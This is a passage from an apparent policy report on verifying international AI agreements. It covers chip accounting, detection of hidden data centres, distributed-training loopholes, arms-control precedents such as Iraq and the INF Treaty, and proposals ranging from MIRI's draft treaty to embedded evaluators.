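Suppose 29 of the 30 re-run intervals match and one doesn't. The cause could be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. Cankaya warns that a state could dismiss real evidence of cheating as a malfunction, but an agreement would soon collapse if the other side treated every malfunction as cheating. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding that the mismatch was either an error or deliberate.

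In this case, inspectors could first re-run the same interval on other machines. If it matched, the inspectors' own equipment was probably at fault. If it failed again, they could re-run the intervals on either side and ask for the site's maintenance records. Baker and colleagues suggest other steps for findings that remain unclear, including more intrusive checks on a narrow point, temporarily halting the computers concerned, and partial penalties. The verdict would still be a political decision.

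### What is ready, and what physical access can replace

None of the methods is ready for use between hostile states.

| Method | Furthest progress so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip logs | Secure boot on commercial chips | Complete logs that a state can't forge |
| Confidential tests | Two pilots between cooperating organisations | Hardware that both rivals trust |
| Re-running of training | Published methods | Shared secure computers and defences against fabricated records |
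| Checks on answers | Working software, tested on open models | Shared secure computers and exact repeatability |
| Network taps | Designs and a slow simulation | A device that works at full speed |
| Power sensors | Proposed ways to compare power use with declared work | Reliable estimates of what honest work should use |

Confidential tests, re-running and checks on answers could all depend on the same secure computers. If a state compromised those computers, all three methods could fail together, so listing them in separate rows overstates their independence.

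Because of these gaps, Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around the hardware layers for now. They found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but engineers have yet to build or attack many of the proposed devices. Funding has been small. One family of secure devices received about $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and a further $2–10 million was expected in 2025 for verification and related hardware. A more recent progress review by Amodo, reported in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, found that the algorithms for re-running had advanced well, but that the security of the computers, the installation of taps and the physical audits were not on track. It also found that nobody had begun attacking the re-running methods to find their weaknesses.

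Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances, and some with existing hardware. But they also say that other agreements would need major investment in new equipment, so the two assessments are partly compatible. Whether existing hardware is enough depends on the rule, since counting chips at a known site is much easier than proving what each chip computed.

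*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees that most of the methods need years of research, but argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, instead of relying on chips that report their own location. Cankaya also expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because no seal or security chip can yet guarantee that a capable state hasn't tampered with the equipment.

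Physical access would also let inspectors restrict what chips can do. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. Suppose the slow connection carries 10 megabits a second. If each chip wrote 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group would send about 8 megabits a second, so it could still serve customers. But if several groups tried to train the 400-billion-weight model together, sending one full set of updates would take more than seven days, and ordinary training requires many thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and guard the site, but they would not need to see any code.

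In the example, the state could put the 2,000 chips that serve customers under such a limit, and inspectors would then have much less need to know what those chips computed. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train large models with far fewer exchanges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists progress in this kind of training among the main difficulties for verification.

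## Showing that no large computing is hidden

Checks on declared computing start at sites inspectors already know about, so they can't reveal a data centre that the state left out of its declaration. To test whether a declaration includes everything the agreement required, inspectors would have to compare it with all the computing the state has, which would mean searching for facilities whose location, size and appearance they don't know.

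The rule determines what a complete declaration must contain. Suppose again that states must declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, a university cluster of 50 chips would need almost 16 years to reach that threshold, so a declaration can omit it and still be complete. A site with 10,000 chips would need 29 days. Inspectors therefore have to find only groups of chips large enough to break the rule in a useful time.

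Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing, the search for hidden chips will fail before efforts to watch known chips or track new ones. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one, and few factories make new ones, but a smaller hidden site is harder to tell from any other building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on research, also treats covert projects as a separate problem.

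### Satellites, heat and electricity

National technical means are satellites, signals interception and other ways of watching a state without its consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that parties to an AI agreement could promise not to interfere with this monitoring, as the United States and Russia did under START.

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment reveals its presence. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of three sizes of site with the time each would need to perform 10²⁵ operations. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

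| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nearly 8 years |

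Satellite images seem to reveal data centres reliably above about 10 megawatts, but only one study supports that threshold. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also bury a site or disguise its heat. They think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but do not rule it out.

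Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual, and only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are that size. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation or a spy inside it. A state could also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

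According to the same source, the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If developers also need only a third as much computing each year for the same result, the power required falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 130 megawatts today would need 27 after one year and less than 6 after two, which is below the size that satellites reliably find. If the agreement kept new chips away from the hidden site, only better methods would reduce the power it needs, and getting below 6 megawatts would take three years.

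Open-source research has located only a small share of the world's AI chips so far. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million most advanced chips. It had looked only for large and visible sites, so most of the other 85% were probably not hidden. A government could search much harder, but it would face an opponent who was trying to hide.

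### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can also work from the number of chips that a country ought to have. The calculation is

chips unaccounted for = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips counted.

Accounting for chips, unlike a search, puts an upper limit on what could be hidden. Suppose a country has acquired 2 million chips, exported 100,000 and scrapped 50,000, and inspectors have counted 1.8 million. The remaining 50,000 may be in storage, broken and thrown away without a record, or in a secret data centre that could reach 10²⁵ operations in six days. The limit depends on how accurate the records are. If the figure for chips acquired is 2% too high, 40,000 of the missing 50,000 never existed.

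Keeping such accounts is easiest for new chips, because few companies make them or their essential parts. Only three firms, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even then, inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

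Smuggling shows how many chips sales and customs records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates:

- It added up the cases in indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, failed shipments and smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
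- It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, and allowed for buyers who didn't use them. This gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both are very uncertain. For the estimate based on known cases, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any adjustment for false or failed cases, 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected and 2.8 million if 10% is.

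Chip accounting can raise an alarm, as one of the cases shows. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Chinese sellers of restricted chips have made little effort to hide, because selling the chips is legal in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg used project documents to identify 39 data centres in western China that were planned to use more than 115,000 restricted chips. A government running a secret project would not advertise its purchases, so outsiders might detect a smaller share of them.

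### People who know about the site

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification for finding hidden data centres, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. None of the three layers needs new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

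Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 39%. With 500 people, it is over 99%. But if strict secrecy and fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance with 500 people falls to 5%.

Governments can try to raise these odds with money and legal protection. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch misused customers' funds. An engineer in a secret military laboratory may have no safe way to claim such a reward, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly and in person. If everyone has to attend, an interview doesn't mark anyone as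 an informer, and inspectors can compare the answers for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

Banks could also report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, though buyers can avoid this by using shell companies. Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources without the other state's permission, but third parties find it hard to check their conclusions.

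### Training spread over many sites

A state might avoid building a large data centre by using distributed training, in which many small sites work on one model over ordinary network connections. Slow connections are the main obstacle, as they would be for the separated groups of chips described earlier. Over a one-gigabit line, sending the 800-gigabyte model after each of 100,000 adjustments would take 20 years. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while before the sites average their results. If the sites averaged only once every 500 adjustments, transmission would take 15 days, though the resulting model might be worse.

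MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found a weakness in MIRI's own proposed agreement, which would require states to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A state could collect thousands of chips at sites just below that limit and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI has since added a limit on memory, equal to that of 16 H100s. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the 400-billion-weight model would need 6.4 terabytes, or five times the limit. Several sites would therefore have to share each copy of the model and exchange data much more often. According to MIRI's simulation, secretly training a frontier model under the new limit would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments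 to scales that nobody has tried.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep such a network secret, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites. MIRI advocates the proposal it is judging here, and its judgement applies to frontier models. At full efficiency, about 50 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. A network of that size would need far fewer technicians, so MIRI's argument is much weaker if 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a dangerous model.

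### How much a state could hide, and for how long

The AI Futures Project estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly set aside 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began preparing a year before an agreement with the United States. The estimate appears in a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that the United States carries out its side competently, and it counts only what China could divert without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for later detection. That many chips could complete the 97-day training run described earlier in about 16 hours.

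Even a small share of the world's computing can therefore be a large amount. The AI Futures Project is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because it thinks a hidden project would progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes that the permitted projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't do, and that the agreement restricts the spread of better methods that a hidden project could copy. The AI Futures Project says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

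These figures concern how much a state could hide, not how likely a rival is to find it by a given date. If the chance of discovery were, hypothetically, 5% a month, a rival would have a 26% chance of finding the project within six months and a 99.8% chance within ten years. So whether a rival finds the project in time depends greatly on how long the project takes.

### What an alarm would mean

The earlier example of false alarms about bids for dominance applies equally to secret sites. With the same figures (a 5% prior chance, a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate), 50 of every 1,000 countries would have secret sites, and 45 of those would set off the alarm. So would 95 of the 950 innocent countries. After an alarm, the chance of a real breach is therefore again only about 32%. Without an alarm, it falls to about 0.6%.

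A second source with the same error rates changes this a great deal if it is independent of the first. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a breach is 81%. If only the first does, the chance falls back to 5%.

Two sources can also give false alarms for the same reason. A new desalination plant, for instance, might use a lot of power and need large cooling equipment. If half of the first source's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, two alarms mean only a 44% chance of a breach. If the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at 32%.

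False alarms are a much bigger problem when analysts search building by building. If one of 1,000 candidate buildings is a secret data centre, a system with the same error rates will wrongly flag about 100 of the others. With 20,000 candidates, it will wrongly flag about 2,000. If inspectors must find smaller sites, there will be more candidates, and they will have to investigate more innocent places.

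After a single alarm, two out of three accused countries would be innocent, so the first response should place little burden on an innocent country. It could be new satellite images, a request for an explanation or a short visit. The stronger steps that Baker and colleagues suggest for unclear findings, such as temporary halts and partial penalties, make more sense after independent confirmation.

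The accused state may refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, or presume that it indicates one. But innocent states also have secrets to protect, so they might refuse a visit too. If 90% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a breach after one alarm from 32% to 59%.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

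Before 1991, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA checked that nobody had diverted the nuclear material Iraq declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Some of the secret work took place in other buildings on the same site. Iraq could pass these checks with a badly incomplete declaration.

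Intelligence agencies had missed most of the programme too. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later uncovered more than 20, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993).

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and accept inspections. Iraq's first declarations left out its uranium enrichment programme. In June 1991, inspectors following up intelligence reports photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using large magnets. Iraq admitted to the programme the next month. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them, so analysts had not expected another country to choose them. Analysts who look only for large AI data centres could make a similar mistake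 if a state spreads its training over many small ones.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention required no declarations and provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much of the weapons work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Satellites could photograph its buildings but couldn't show whether the equipment inside was producing vaccines or weapons.

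In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists disagreed for years about the cause. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

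The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the organisation was founded. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later said the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. This delay is strong evidence that large secret projects are not always exposed quickly. Many of the employees knew only their own part of the work, and the state watched them closely and restricted their travel abroad.

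### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003, and found no stockpiles. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004, the CIA's Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

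In 2005, a presidential commission on the intelligence failure in Iraq reported that almost all the information about supposed mobile biological laboratories had come from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His claims had appeared in many reports, which made them look better supported than they were. The commission also found that analysts had taken more frequent sightings of certain tanker trucks as a sign of growing chemical weapons activity, but the sightings may have increased only because satellites were taking more pictures.

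Iraq's earlier concealment made analysts less willing to accept that the inspectors had found nothing. Someone who is 80% sure that a country has a forbidden programme should still put the chance at 31% after a search finds nothing, if the search would detect a programme 90% of the time and has a 10% false-alarm rate. Iraq also couldn't fully account for its old weapons, because it had destroyed many of them in secret and without adequate records. A state that scrapped AI chips in the same way would leave a similar gap in its accounts, so inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed.

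## Inspection treaties and bodies: precedents and proposals

UN inspectors reached defeated Iraq within six weeks of the Security Council's 1991 resolution, but the United States and China would have to negotiate their inspections. Earlier negotiations produced very different systems. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) points out that they vary in how many inspection mechanisms they have and how much access these give.

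| System | What it checks | Who inspects | How intrusive | From first formal talks to working checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Civilian nuclear material and plants | IAEA staff | High: regular visits, seals, cameras | 8 years (1954–1962) | Good on declared material; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side's own inspectors | Very high: permanent posts at a factory | 6.6 years (1981–1988) | Both sides destroyed all 2,692 missiles; treaty ended in 2019 after the US accused Russia of building a banned one |
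| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons stocks and certain chemical plants | Staff of the OPCW, an international body | High at declared sites | 17 years (1980–1997) | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing routinely | Nobody | None | No inspections in over 50 years | Missed the Soviet programme |
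| Test-ban monitoring | Signs of nuclear explosions | An international network of sensors | Low: almost entirely remote | 12 years (1994–2006) | Detected North Korea's six tests from 2006 to 2017; treaty still not in force |

The durations depend on the starting date. Diplomats first negotiated over a complete test ban in 1958, and counting from then would make the last figure 48 years.

The INF Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors the most access. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the Americans stayed for two decades, with the later years under the START treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States set up a new agency in 1988 to train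 its inspectors and escort the Soviet ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, although the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it knows about the site, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much. The accused state can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into a disputed site. With 12 hours' notice, that gives it up to five days, during which it could copy a model's weights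 abroad hundreds of times.

States can also withdraw access they once gave. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and six months later it suspended its participation. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check that the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the treaty-based approach now that there are three leading nuclear powers instead of two.

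### What the durations mean for AI

Suppose a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁶ operations took as long as the INF Treaty, 6.6 years from the first session to the first inspection. At the start, a developer would need about 30,000 of the chips in the earlier examples to complete a run of that size in 97 days. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could get the same capability in the same time with about 20 chips by the first inspection. At the slower rate of 1.8 times a year, the developer would need about 600. Either way, inspectors would have to look for something closer to a server room, using procedures that negotiators had designed for warehouses.

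Efficiency may not improve that steadily for so long. The INF figure also includes 15 months when the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks. Inspections began less than seven months after the two leaders signed. The chemical convention took over four years from signature to inspection, because enough states had to ratify it first. So governments could probably set up an inspection system for AI within a year or so if they already agreed on the rules and had working equipment. They could save more time by letting a technical body adjust the thresholds, instead of reopening the treaty whenever one went out of date.

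### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990. One reason was that American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. Seismic readings depend on the local rock as well as on the size of the explosion. A tenfold increase in explosive power adds roughly 0.75 to the magnitude. If the harder rock at the Soviet test site added another 0.4, an analyst who used the formula for Nevada would overestimate the explosion by a factor of

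10^(0.4/0.75) ≈ 3.4.

A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of 340 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists attributed the high yield estimates to the rock at the test site.

The American and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to measure each other's nuclear tests on site. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismometers. In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The negotiators then wrote both methods into new verification rules, which the two presidents signed in June 1990.

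Unofficial work had begun even earlier, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the Soviet test site. Mikhail Gorbachev was already more open to inspection than earlier Soviet leaders, so the experiment is good evidence that joint technical work can turn political willingness into usable rules, but weaker evidence that it can create that willingness.

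Panda and McKeon draw on this history to advise people working on AI to prepare the technical side now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. They propose an expert verification exchange and want AI and nuclear weapons specialists to talk to each other more. Joint work could usefully produce the estimates of honest power use that are still needed for the sensors described earlier. American and Chinese engineers could each run an agreed training job on public data while the other side measured the power, so neither would need to show the other a commercial or military model.

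### Four proposals for AI

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (July 2025) surveys the technical options for checking AI, including which agreements states could verify and what they would need to build first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of AI that would far exceed human abilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

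| Proposal | Who inspects | What triggers action | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | The states themselves or a shared institution, helped by special hardware | Evidence that computing broke an agreed rule | Depends on the agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence agencies checking independently | A forbidden training run, too many chips outside monitored sites, or banned research | Sanctions and visa bans; disruption of the project if necessary |
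| IAEA-style agency | International staff | Discrepancies in a declaration, or signs of undeclared work | The agency's board reports to the UN Security Council |
| Amodei | Independent evaluators working inside companies | An incident or a broken safety commitment | Evaluators report it; no fixed penalty |

**The Oxford report.** Harack and colleagues have three main findings:

- States could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.
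- Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, above all weapons, face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement.
- Research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

They test their conclusions against four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. A verification plan that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

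The report compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They could already verify a joint project that pools their AI resources, much as European countries once pooled coal and steel. They could also share chips or knowledge about risks if they accepted some danger of misuse. States could not verify rules for data centres today but could after five years, while joint detection of AI emergencies would only reach "maybe". Verification of rules for AI weapons would improve from "very limited" to "limited".

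The data-centre rating depends on two things that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale: simple verification devices installed in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run confidential checks. The four assumptions make the inspectors' task harder, but they don't allow for the engineering taking ten years instead of five. The engineering timeline is the more doubtful part of the forecast, given the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list.

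The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is severe, since the model in the earlier example used 34 times as many operations and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as many. People could keep using existing models. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds.

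Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, because chips can't yet report their own use securely. Outside monitored sites, the limit would be 16 H100-equivalents. At the speed used earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days for one of 10²². The chip limit would therefore make it hard to reach the upper threshold outside monitored sites, but someone could still reach the lower one, where a run needs approval, without exceeding the limit.

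Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, others would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join and would sanction those that refuse. They accept that the treaty would give up America's lead, might leak secrets and lacks political support today. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI version is stricter than most proposals because it also restricts research, and its case rests largely on the belief that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. A government worried mainly about hacking might decide that the treaty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

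The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a board of 35 countries. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the rest. The board can report a violation to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions, but the agency has no power to punish anyone. If an AI agency were built the same way, the United States and China could each veto any Security Council measure against themselves, so the agency would be more useful for reassuring each of them about third countries than about the other.

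Nuclear verification can be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agreement to limit the programme came 13 years later. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied.

One advantage of an international agency over inspection by rivals is that it can choose its staff. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without leading AI companies make better inspectors because they have no such companies to favour and could make little use of stolen methods. It proposes Australia, but concedes that Beijing would not see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

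**Evaluators inside companies.** Amodei proposes evaluators who would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, both during training and before a release. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic adopted the idea voluntarily, and in October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. This is much better access than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

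These evaluators still have limited independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly, and that the company's other evaluators have less access. Companies also choose their own evaluators and can end a voluntary arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law on advanced AI with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators.

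Such a law would help the American government understand its own companies, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. Anthropic also does not share its model architecture with METR, and repeating part of a training run would require it. Their arrangement could still be useful practice for a treaty, because Anthropic and METR have had to agree on what inspectors may see, what they may publish and who decides on redactions. Amodei's plan leaves coordination with China to a later step and does not specify who would inspect whom.

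### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Most of these proposals draw on nuclear history, and some specialists think they rely on it too heavily. Panda and Chris LaRoche criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy.

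Comparing thresholds supports the critics. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if it is ready for use. The figure has lasted for decades because the physics doesn't change. The computing needed for a given AI capability, however, may fall by two-thirds each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, it would be 0.3 kilograms after three years, and inspectors would have to replace most of their methods. Plutonium also has few civilian uses, whereas hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same AI chips.

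These differences are a strong argument against a single agency that would license all AI, but a weaker one against a narrow rule for very large training runs, which need scarce equipment. The lessons about negotiation may still apply where the technical comparison fails. In his essay with McKeon, Panda himself calls verification one area where the troubled analogy still offers useful guidance. Baker (2023) is more hopeful about the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and recommends building an incomplete verification system early so that governments can quickly close its gaps once they have the political will.

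### Negotiators who expect no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a company that wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In 2026 they interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China won't reach an AI treaty if things continue as they are. On Liron Shapira's podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

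Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the nuclear test-ban treaty didn't win even half. But the United States can make agreements without a two-thirds vote. In 1972 Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers by ordinary majorities, and Barack Obama joined the 2015 agreement with Iran without asking for ratification. The drawback is that such agreements can be easy to leave, as the Iran agreement was for Obama's successor. The Senate is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the two countries will conclude a formal treaty, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could agree on inspections at all.

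Other objections concern China's intentions. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at AI talks in Geneva in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage instead of taking the risks seriously. He adds that more Chinese researchers now take them seriously. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI limits because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to them. If they are right about Beijing, a treaty without inspections would be foolish, but good inspections would remove much of the advantage they fear. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable limit on American companies, because other countries could use it to catch up. Inspections would not answer that objection if those countries caught up without breaking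 the rules.

### Preparing for a crisis

Proponents reply that politics can change faster than engineering. The Harrises expect an "AI Chernobyl", an accident with a large death toll that would frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating. They warn that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China had stopped. According to the Hindustan Times, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai also thinks the two countries might need an accident or crisis before they take concrete steps. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for leaders to adopt when that moment comes.

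Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which helped bring about the partial test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty less than ten months later, but it did not cover underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections to verify. A crisis may therefore make governments more willing to sign an agreement, but how much they can agree to depends on the verification tools they already have.

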